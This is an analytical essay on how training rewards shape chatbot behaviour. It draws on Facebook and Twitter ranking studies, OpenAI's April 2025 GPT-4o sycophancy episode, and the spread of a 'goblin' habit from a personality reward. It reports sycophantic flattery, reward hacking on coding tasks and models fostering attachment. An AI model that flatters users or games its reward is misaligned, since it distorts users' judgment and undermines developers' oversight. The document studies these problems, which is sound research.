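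A Facebook spokesperson defended the change in Fox Business's *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, saying that it was meant to prompt conversations between family and friends, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. The second point is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for those divisions, but it doesn't address the internal finding that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

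In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. It also stopped using predicted reshares to promote posts about civic matters and health, but was reluctant to extend that fix to other subjects if it reduced interactions. This is the best historical case for the fourth view, because the company judged a fix to its metric partly by whether it would lower that metric.

Facebook is only a partial parallel for chatbots. It ranked other people's posts, and much of the damage came from publishers who changed what they wrote to suit the ranking. ChatGPT has no publishers, but training adjusts its answers to whatever scores well, and can do so far faster than newsrooms changed their habits. Replacing "time spent" with a measure that sounds closer to wellbeing may therefore fail faster in a chatbot, if the measure rewards arguments or attachment as readily as help.

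### Engagement and stated preferences

The Facebook documents can't separate the effect of the ranking from everything else that happened in 2018. Milli and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

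The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked its tweets slightly more than the other feed's overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. A company that chose between the two feeds by time spent would therefore have kept the engagement ranking, even though users said they wanted its political tweets less.

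The researchers had expected the engagement feed to leave people happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms test for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. It left them slightly happier but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, so the exact effect sizes may not hold elsewhere.

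This may be partly because an algorithm can count an objection as interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research in which users replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the algorithm then showed them more such posts. A chatbot developer that counts messages could misread objections in the same way, since a user who writes five times to correct an error sends more messages than one who gets the right answer at once.

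Other experiments tested what a platform would lose by ranking differently. *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) reports a field experiment that reduced the toxic content people saw. Users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and they saw and clicked fewer ads. Some of the lost time went to other platforms, including Reddit. A manager who ran this as an A/B test and looked at revenue would have a clear reason to reject the less toxic version.

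Northwestern University (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a redesigned feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, using roughly 20 million posts over two months. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. The two findings are compatible, because people can enjoy a service just as much while using it less. Which version the company keeps then depends on whether it selects by enjoyment or by use.

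Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets using the survey answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated this, since it probably contained few civil posts from opponents. A variant that used hostility to break ties did better.

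Even so, people asked for more content that agreed with them, and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is the same kind of stated preference. A developer that switched from return visits to ratings when choosing models could still release candidate E.

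## Whether a behaviour disappears when its reward is removed

The four views differ on what happens when a developer removes the reward that caused a behaviour. Optimists expect the behaviour to disappear once the model has trained without that reward, while pessimists expect some of it to stay in the weights. People who would correct outputs don't need the behaviour to disappear. Those who blame the company's decisions expect another reward or release to bring back something similar.

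OpenAI has twice named a reward that it believes contributed to an unwanted behaviour. The first behaviour was GPT-4o's flattery of users in April 2025, and the second was a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew from one model to the next after November 2025. OpenAI is the main source for both cases, and nobody outside the company has examined the rewards or the training runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

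Each of the update's changes, including the thumbs-up signal, had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well in automated tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not explicitly flag it in hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model because its test results were good, despite the testers' vague unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

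The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, hoping to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable. OpenAI's account doesn't include the wording of the new prompt or any measurement of its effect.

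OpenAI's explanation changed during that week. On 29 April, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this statement "relatively thin". OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May identified the thumbs-up signal, but only as one likely contributor.

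OpenAI also promised to change how it chooses which models to release, by adding sycophancy tests and treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results are good. Those who hold the fourth view can fairly point out that such a rule might have stopped the April model regardless of which rewards had produced it.

### Restoring old weights

A rollback replaces one set of weights with another. OpenAI's rollback undid the whole update at once, including the thumbs-up signal, the memory change and the newer data. The flattery stopped because OpenAI withdrew that version of the model, so the rollback doesn't show that retraining would have removed it.

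OpenAI has not reported either of two experiments that would have come closer to showing whether the flattery disappears when its reward is removed. It could have repeated the update from the same starting point without the thumbs-up signal, to find out whether the flattery depended on that signal. It could also have trained the flattering model further without the signal, to find out whether the habit fades once the model has learned it. The results might well differ. In the invented business-plan example, starting again gave 88% candid answers, but retraining the flattering model gave only 73%.

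The older GPT-4o was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI described it only as more balanced, and GPT-5 later scored much better than GPT-4o on the company's own sycophancy test. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviours linked to users' delusions, scores GPT-4o at 36.7 for endorsing delusions and GPT-5.4 at 1.2, where lower is better. OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times under the same name, so the 36.7 may not apply to the version it restored in April 2025.

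GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 18.5 on the same measure. OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal only in the April 2025 update, so a model could go along with delusions without it. GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorses a delusion, yet it still gives positive affirmation nearly as often as GPT-4 Turbo (61.7 compared with 64.3). Affirmation is often appropriate, but these scores suggest that the most dangerous form of agreement can fall sharply while a model's general warmth changes little.

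Removing a reward can undo only what that reward added. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that already scored high for sycophancy after the supervised stage, and training on people's preferences changed the score only slightly. The researchers then altered the reward to discourage sycophancy, but the score stayed near its supervised-stage level even when the change was strong enough to start lowering the model's general accuracy. They found few clearly sycophantic answers in the preference data, apart from a cluster about physics, and suggest that the training therefore had too few examples to reduce the trait. The same kind of intervention did work on traits that the preference data represented clearly.

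### GPT-4o's retirement

After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o each day. With several hundred million users, that is still several hundred thousand people, and the figure probably understates demand because free users couldn't choose the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users were protesting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI had already said that their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with a "Friendly" style and a control for warmth. It had therefore restored some of GPT-4o's manner as an option while withdrawing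 the model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model stayed available through the API, the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI replaced the flattering version with an older one, later replaced that with a successor, and has never reported retraining the flattering version.

### A reward that favoured goblins

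The second case offers more evidence about training. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for one personality, "Nerdy", called for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI also used a reward signal in training meant to encourage this style.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

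The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 and led to a second investigation. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Even so, a third of the mentions were in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to look for the cause. Codex compared the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. This figure doesn't show how strong the preference was, but even a small one is enough to cause the behaviour if training applies it repeatedly.

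The formula for the best policy shows why. If β is 0.2 and mentioning a goblin adds 0.1 to an answer's reward, one round of training multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(0.1 / 0.2) ≈ 1.65. If the developer trains the next model on the resulting answers, the next round starts from the higher rate, and after n rounds the odds have grown by a factor of exp(0.5n). Four rounds would raise a rate of 0.1% to about 0.7%.

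If the developer removes the reward before the fifth round, the factor for that round is exp(0), which is 1, so the rate stays at 0.7%. Removing the reward stops the growth, but nothing in the training pushes the rate back down. To lower it, the developer has to penalise goblins or change the examples the model starts from. The figures are invented, but OpenAI describes a loop of this kind.

### How the habit spread

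OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Equal proportional increases can differ greatly in absolute size. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% are both fivefold. The finding is therefore compatible with goblins being heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses.

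The habit could spread because every personality uses the same weights. OpenAI also identified a second route through the training data. Playful answers earned high rewards, and some of them mentioned goblins, so the model began to write more such answers. The model's answers then went into the supervised training data, and a model trained on them learned the word by imitation. When OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were the same kind of tic, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

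Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), prompted partly by this case, studied when such a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin". Each training run used one system prompt, and the researchers then tested the model under others. They subtracted the average goblin rate under the other prompts from the rate under the training prompt, so a large gap means that the habit was largely limited to the training prompt.

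When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the gap was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was 16.6 points in one model and 9.6 in the other. The researchers propose that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, training under a prompt close to the default changes that shared character, while training under a distant prompt has a more local effect. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, a prompt's distance from the default, measured before training, correlated with the gap afterwards at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

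A model's earlier training also affected the gap. In a test with three training prompts, the average gap for goblins was 63.5 points. When the researchers first trained the goblin behaviour into the model with no system prompt, the gap after the later training fell to 4.8 points. Part of this drop is expected because the first stage had already put goblins into the model's ordinary answers. But earlier goblin training also reduced the gap for sycophancy learned later, from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The size of such effects varied between behaviours.

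These results make OpenAI's loop more plausible. In a fresh model, a habit learned under a playful prompt might have stayed largely within that personality. Once goblins entered the general supervised data, they could become part of the default character, and the effects of later training on the personality would spread more easily. However, the experiment trained models by imitation instead of rewards, and the models had only about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

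Zhao and colleagues also tried to prevent the spread without removing its cause. If f₀ is the model before training, f the model in training and s the default prompt, they added the penalty

E[KL(f₀(·|s,x) ‖ f(·|s,x))]

to the usual objective. It discourages changes in how the model answers under the default prompt, while leaving it free to change under the training prompt. In one model trained as a "helpful assistant", the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, and the rate under the training prompt stayed near 60%.

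In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment on programming tasks, a similar penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2%, even though the flawed reward stayed in place. The researchers think the penalty kept the model from trying the exploit often enough for the reward to reinforce it. So although a behaviour can outlast its reward, it can also fail to develop while the reward remains.

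### What OpenAI did about the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 and attributes a subsequent drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking's goblin mentions to that change. Users could no longer select the prompt that most often produced goblins, so the drop isn't evidence that the model had unlearned anything.

For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. Removing the reward means training no longer encourages the model to mention goblins more. Filtering keeps a new model from learning the habit from old answers, which removing the reward alone would not do.

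Both steps came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy responses. This is the clearest evidence in either case that a behaviour can continue after a developer removes the setting it was rewarded for. It is weaker evidence that some of the behaviour resists retraining, because OpenAI was still training GPT-5.5 on examples that often mentioned goblins.

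OpenAI therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex never to mention goblins, several other named creatures or any animal "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the line appeared in code OpenAI had published. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), *Wired* reported the instruction on a Tuesday, and OpenAI posted its explanation the next day. The explanation included a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants the creatures back, which would work only if the habit were still in the model's weights.

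This kind of instruction may be better at suppressing a word than a disposition. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests accepted all of them with no system prompt. With an instruction to refuse in the system prompt, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none.

Outside attempts to detect the models' habit of mentioning goblins also show how easily a test can miss a habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, describes about an hour of simple questions to models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins in any of ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The post took these results as evidence that reinforcement learning wasn't the cause, but OpenAI later explained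 the habit as a result of reinforcement learning.

The post also quotes the leaderboard LM Arena, which reported that goblins and similar creatures became more common in its own traffic with successive GPT models, through GPT-5.5, when no instruction suppressed them. This supports OpenAI's account of the increase, but not of its cause. If a few dozen answers after a repair didn't show a habit, that would be poor evidence that the habit had gone.

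### The repairs side by side

| Case and cause named by OpenAI | Remedy | Layer | Speed | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery: thumbs-up signal combined with other changes | New system prompt | Around the model | Same night | No published figure |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Return to the earlier version | Weights, by replacement | About 24 hours | No before-and-after figure |
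| Goblins: reward for the Nerdy style, then reused answers | Nerdy personality withdrawn | Around the model | Once users lost the setting | Fewer goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Goblins | Reward removed and data filtered | Weights, through new training | From a later model | No published rate |
| Goblins | Instruction in Codex | Around the model | During testing of GPT-5.5 | No figure from OpenAI |

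Withdrawing a setting is the only remedy credited with a published drop in the behaviour. No results have been published in either case for retraining with a corrected reward, the remedy that matters most to the optimists. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores are not such a result, because OpenAI added a penalty for sycophancy and changed much else about the model.

GPT-5.6 is the most likely place to find the missing result. OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July 2026, nearly four months after withdrawing the Nerdy personality, but hasn't said when the model's training began. Updated versions of GPT-5.6 replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). OpenAI had already tracked how often earlier models mentioned goblins in a week of ordinary use, so it could have compared the weeks before and after the change. Neither OpenAI nor an outside group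 appears to have published a goblin rate for GPT-5.6 or any later model.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if goblin mentions fell almost to zero, we wouldn't know which change had worked. Testing this would require training one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered. If the first still mentioned goblins and the second didn't, the examples in the data would matter more than the reward by that stage.

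A word is also unusually easy to trace. OpenAI could search billions of words for "goblin" and separate the answers containing it from the rest, though someone still had to decide that the mentions of frogs were legitimate. Flattery is harder to identify. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the reporter's five informal tests suggested otherwise. Counting cases can't settle the disagreement without an agreed way to recognise flattery.

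Engagement-seeking would be even harder to remove, though OpenAI's method might help with parts of it. The company could take pairs of answers to the same request, where only one ends by inviting another message, and check which one its reward signals score higher. Someone would first have to separate useful questions from those that only prolong the conversation. If answers that only prolong the conversation had entered the supervised data, as the goblins did, a search for particular words would miss some of them, and the next model could learn from those even after the company removed the reward.

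## Whether user wellbeing can be measured and rewarded

A developer that removes a bad reward needs a replacement. User wellbeing is the obvious candidate, but it needs a separate measure only if approval and use fail to track it. Since 2025, several research teams have tested whether they do by randomly assigning people to different assistants or kinds of conversation, then recording how much people liked the experience and how they fared afterwards.

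### Liking an assistant and being better off

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 Americans to discuss a real past conflict with a model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed users' conduct about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour.

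Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher. A developer choosing between the two versions by quality ratings or by whether people intended to return would have picked the one that left them less inclined to reconcile.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in dilemmas where online voters had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on judgment were larger there. The researchers also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like. This made no measurable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making an assistant sound less warm may therefore not reduce the harm if it still endorses the same conduct.

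The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, and the "dependence" in the title refers to trust and willingness to return. The experiments also had no neutral assistant for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, no outsider had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

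*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled part of this gap with a three-week trial of 1,364 people. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an assistant, which agreed with the first group, challenged the second, and gave the third several perspectives without taking sides. A fourth group used no AI. Participants found the agreeable assistant more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better and more understood after talking to it.

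Over the three weeks, however, its users reported less satisfaction with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral assistant did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with others as before, and they showed no increase in intellectual humility or in how understood they felt by the people around them. The difference in satisfaction is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory.

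Their explanation is that users began comparing other people with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the assistant by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 for those with the agreeable assistant. Statistically, this smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Conversation ratings are unlikely to detect such harm, because the harm is to how users feel about their friends and family.

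An assistant's advice might still do people good, even if they judge it badly at the time. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

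The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, job satisfaction and similar matters into one wellbeing score. The advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who had followed the advice rated its effect on them about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. So a user acting on personal advice, or later saying that it helped, is not good evidence that the advice improved the user's life.

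A single 20-minute talk with a human adviser might not have raised these scores three weeks later either. The trial also had no group that avoided chatbots, so it only compared two uses of GPT-4o and can't show whether both helped.

### How approval changes over a month

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for longer and controlled the assistant's behaviour more precisely. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations, to strengthen or weaken one trait, relationship-seeking, which includes showing emotion, claiming life experience and expressing interest in the user. They varied the vector's strength to make five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from coldly formal to very intimate. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked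 to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the formal ones. Developers usually collect preferences in single conversations, which in this trial would have made the advantage look nearly three times as large as it was a month later.

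Later ratings would have solved only part of the problem, because how much users liked an assistant and how much they missed it changed in different ways. Users of the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when their conversations ended, and stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as wanting the assistant more but liking it less over the month. They estimate that one extra person falls into this group for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a formal one.

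None of this showed up in the standard wellbeing measures. After a month, the warm and formal groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) in emotional health and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 in social health. Warmth therefore had no detectable effect on general wellbeing. Anyone who wants to reward wellbeing has to decide whether growing attachment without a measurable change in health counts against an assistant.

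### What time in the product measures

The trial by OpenAI and MIT mentioned earlier comes closest to testing engagement. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, for nine groups in total. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

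The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these differences.

In the randomised part of the trial, people talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text. For a given amount of time, however, users of the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than users of text. Adjusting for time somewhat favours the voice, because it excludes any harm the voice did by keeping people talking longer. Even so, a developer who simply penalised minutes of use could discourage a version that is better for users per minute.

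The outcomes also conflicted. At equal usage, people assigned personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended conversations, but less dependent on the chatbot. A single wellbeing score would have to weight loneliness against dependence, and the trial can't determine those weights.

An average wellbeing score could also hide harm to a minority, just as an average return rate can. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations for the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

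A developer also needs a comparison group, because people's feelings about an assistant change with use even if the assistant stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The model had access to their earlier conversations, to their answers to a survey, or to no information about them. Repeated use changed how close, competent and useful the model seemed more than personalisation did. A company that added memory to its assistant and then saw users grow closer to it could easily credit the memory by mistake.

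### What a wellbeing reward has to specify

These trials measured repair after conflict, social satisfaction, attachment, loneliness and general mental health, and their results are not entirely consistent. Before a developer can reward wellbeing, someone has to define it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (cited earlier as *Position*), divide that decision into three parts: how far ahead to measure, whose interests to count and what role the assistant should play. They argue that training on approval settles all three by default. It measures at the end of each answer, counts only the current user and makes the assistant comply unless a safety rule applies.

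One proposal is to measure outcomes days or weeks later, such as less regret, steady progress towards a goal or more accurate beliefs. Psychologists already use tested questionnaires for some of this, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Measuring later gets closer to what matters, but it also gives other events in a person's life more time to affect the result.

The trials give an idea of how much data that takes. A developer would need about 400 people for each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the fall in social satisfaction. Detecting a difference of 0.05, the most that Kirk and colleagues' margin allows for emotional health, would take about 6,300 per version. ChatGPT has more than enough users for either. Wellbeing can therefore be measured well enough to help a company choose between finished models,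 a choice that return visits also influence.

The experiments on conflict raise the question of whose interests count. A user who leaves convinced that she was right may be content, while the friend she owes an apology never appears in the company's data. Under a reward based only on the user's wellbeing, that conversation could count as a success. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people and checks on whether the assistant affirms some groups of users more readily than others. They don't explain how to learn about the friend, and the assistant has only the user's account of the quarrel.

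They suggest that users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The same candid answer can be welcome from a coach and irritating from a concierge. Their proposal is for an opt-in mode, and they accept approval as a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising. A company could adopt it in full without changing the default assistant's training.

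### Paternalism and choice

Many people will object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the role themselves, get a short reason tied to their own goals whenever the assistant pushes back, and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults, labels and the framing of the menu can still steer people, and want someone to audit those too.

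Letting users choose their assistant is less paternalistic but may also reduce the benefit, because the people with most to gain from a challenging assistant may be the least likely to choose it. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%. Those people tended to say that it was easy to talk to and understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often cited objective advice.

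A choice made after a few minutes may not be a settled preference, though. In the month-long trial, people warmed to the formal versions they had found less engaging at first. Developers could offer a mode for two weeks and then ask users whether they want to keep it, which would respect users' autonomy and still show more about what they want.

Asking users later whether they regret following the assistant's advice lets them judge it by their own standards, rather than imposing an outcome on them. This is the better answer to the charge of paternalism, provided that the assistant hasn't also influenced their later judgment.

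### Three signals and what they cost

Training a model takes far more scores than choosing between finished models. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues paid in the five-day trial of personalised advice, the 992 participants earned about $55,000 for 4,960 conversations, or roughly $11 per conversation. That is cheap for testing a product but very expensive for training one, particularly since the company gets thumbs-up ratings for free.

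Anderson and colleagues therefore describe three kinds of training signal that require different amounts of resources. Their example is the user mentioned earlier who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and being told "they're probably just busy". That answer is harmless once, but not when it is repeated for weeks.

The easiest signals to collect are markers that a grader can score on each answer. Psychological research suggests some candidates, such as whether the answer helps the user live with uncertainty, invites them to consider the other person's perspective, and keeps sympathy separate from agreement. "They're probably just busy" would lose points on the first marker because it settles a question nobody can yet answer. An answer would score higher if it acknowledged how unpleasant the waiting is, said that the messages could mean several things, and asked what the user would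 want to know by the end of the month.

The marker about perspective has some support. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. But, as the proposal acknowledges, none of these markers has yet been linked to a better life. In the trial of GPT-4o's advice, some participants got a version whose prompt drew on psychological therapies, including cognitive behavioural therapy and goal-setting. Their wellbeing was no better than that of participants who got a minimal prompt, so behaviour that looks therapeutic may do little for the user.

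Markers are also easy to satisfy superficially. A model could agree with everything the user says and then add "of course, he may see it differently." A marker for soothing language would have similar faults. In 2026 users complained that ChatGPT's calming language was condescending, yet a grader that scored single answers for calm and concern might have rated that language well.

A value model provides a signal that takes more work to obtain. It predicts from the conversation so far how things will eventually turn out for the user. To train one, the developer needs real outcomes for a sample of conversations. The model can then score any number of other conversations, as a reward model does for preferences.

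The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes. Training would favour a conversation after which the user reports clarity or little regret over one that ends with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". The developer doesn't have to decide which answer made the difference. But the two conversations usually involve different people with different troubles, and a user whose partner turns out to be kind will report less regret whatever the assistant said. To average out such differences, the developer needs many pairs and should assign users to versions of the assistant at random.

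### Follow-up and privacy

Value models and comparisons of whole conversations both depend on users telling the company how things went. To connect an outcome with an answer, the company has to keep the conversation and contact the user later to learn, for example, whether a marriage they had asked about survived. Critics can reasonably see this as surveillance justified as care. It could also give a company that sells advertising very intimate records of its users' lives.

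Anderson and colleagues accept the danger and ask for follow-ups that are voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy. They add that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives over time, and that nobody checks those effects. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but the follow-up data would be just as sensitive.

Voluntary follow-up also introduces bias. About 95% of participants returned for the second session of the GPT-4o advice trial, but they came from a paid research platform. Unpaid users of a commercial product would probably respond far less often. Someone who took bad advice and is going through a separation may ignore the follow-up message or may have deleted the app, while a satisfied user replies. The score would then make the assistant look better than it is, and training on it would favour whatever pleases the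 people who reply.

A company could pay a random sample of users to take part in follow-up and train the value model on their outcomes, so that it collects intimate details from a few thousand consenting people instead of from every user. The value model would still have to work for users unlike those in the sample, including people in crisis, whom researchers often exclude from studies for good ethical reasons.

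### Assigning credit for a late outcome

Even an honest follow-up gives one score for many answers. The developer must then work out which answers deserve the credit or blame, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. The reassurance example, with invented figures, shows why this matters.

Suppose a woman asks the assistant once a week for four weeks whether a man who rarely replies is interested in her. A reassuring answer earns 0.9 for approval and a candid one 0.6. Four reassuring answers therefore earn 3.6, and four candid ones 2.4. Now the developer adds a wellbeing reward of size w, which the assistant earns if she says two weeks later that she sees her situation clearly. She does so 20% of the time after four reassuring answers and 80% of the time after four candid ones. The expected totals are

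reassuring: 3.6 + 0.2w

candid: 2.4 + 0.8w

Candour earns the higher total only if w is greater than 2. With w at 1, the developer could truthfully say that it rewards long-term wellbeing, but its training would still favour reassurance, because approval comes four times and the outcome only once.

Suppose the assistant reassures her three times and is candid in the fourth week, and she later reports seeing things clearly. If training gives all four answers equal credit for the good outcome, it strengthens the reassurance along with the candour. Over enough conversations, training corrects this error, because conversations with more reassurance end badly more often. But this learning is slow and noisy, and in the meantime a signal that arrives immediately, such as approval, will have more influence on the assistant.

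A value model can spread the late score over the individual answers. Let s be the conversation before an answer, s′ the conversation after it, and Φ the value model's prediction of the final outcome. Potential-based shaping, a method that Ng and colleagues published in 1999, adds to each answer's reward the quantity

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 1, each answer simply earns the change in the forecast. If the outcome counts as 1 when she sees her situation clearly and 0 otherwise, the four weeks might look like this, leaving approval aside:

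| Step | Forecast before | Forecast after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, reassuring | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Week 2, reassuring | 0.48 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Week 3, reassuring | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Week 4, candid | 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.27 |
| Follow-up: good outcome | 0.60 | 1 (actual) | +0.40 |

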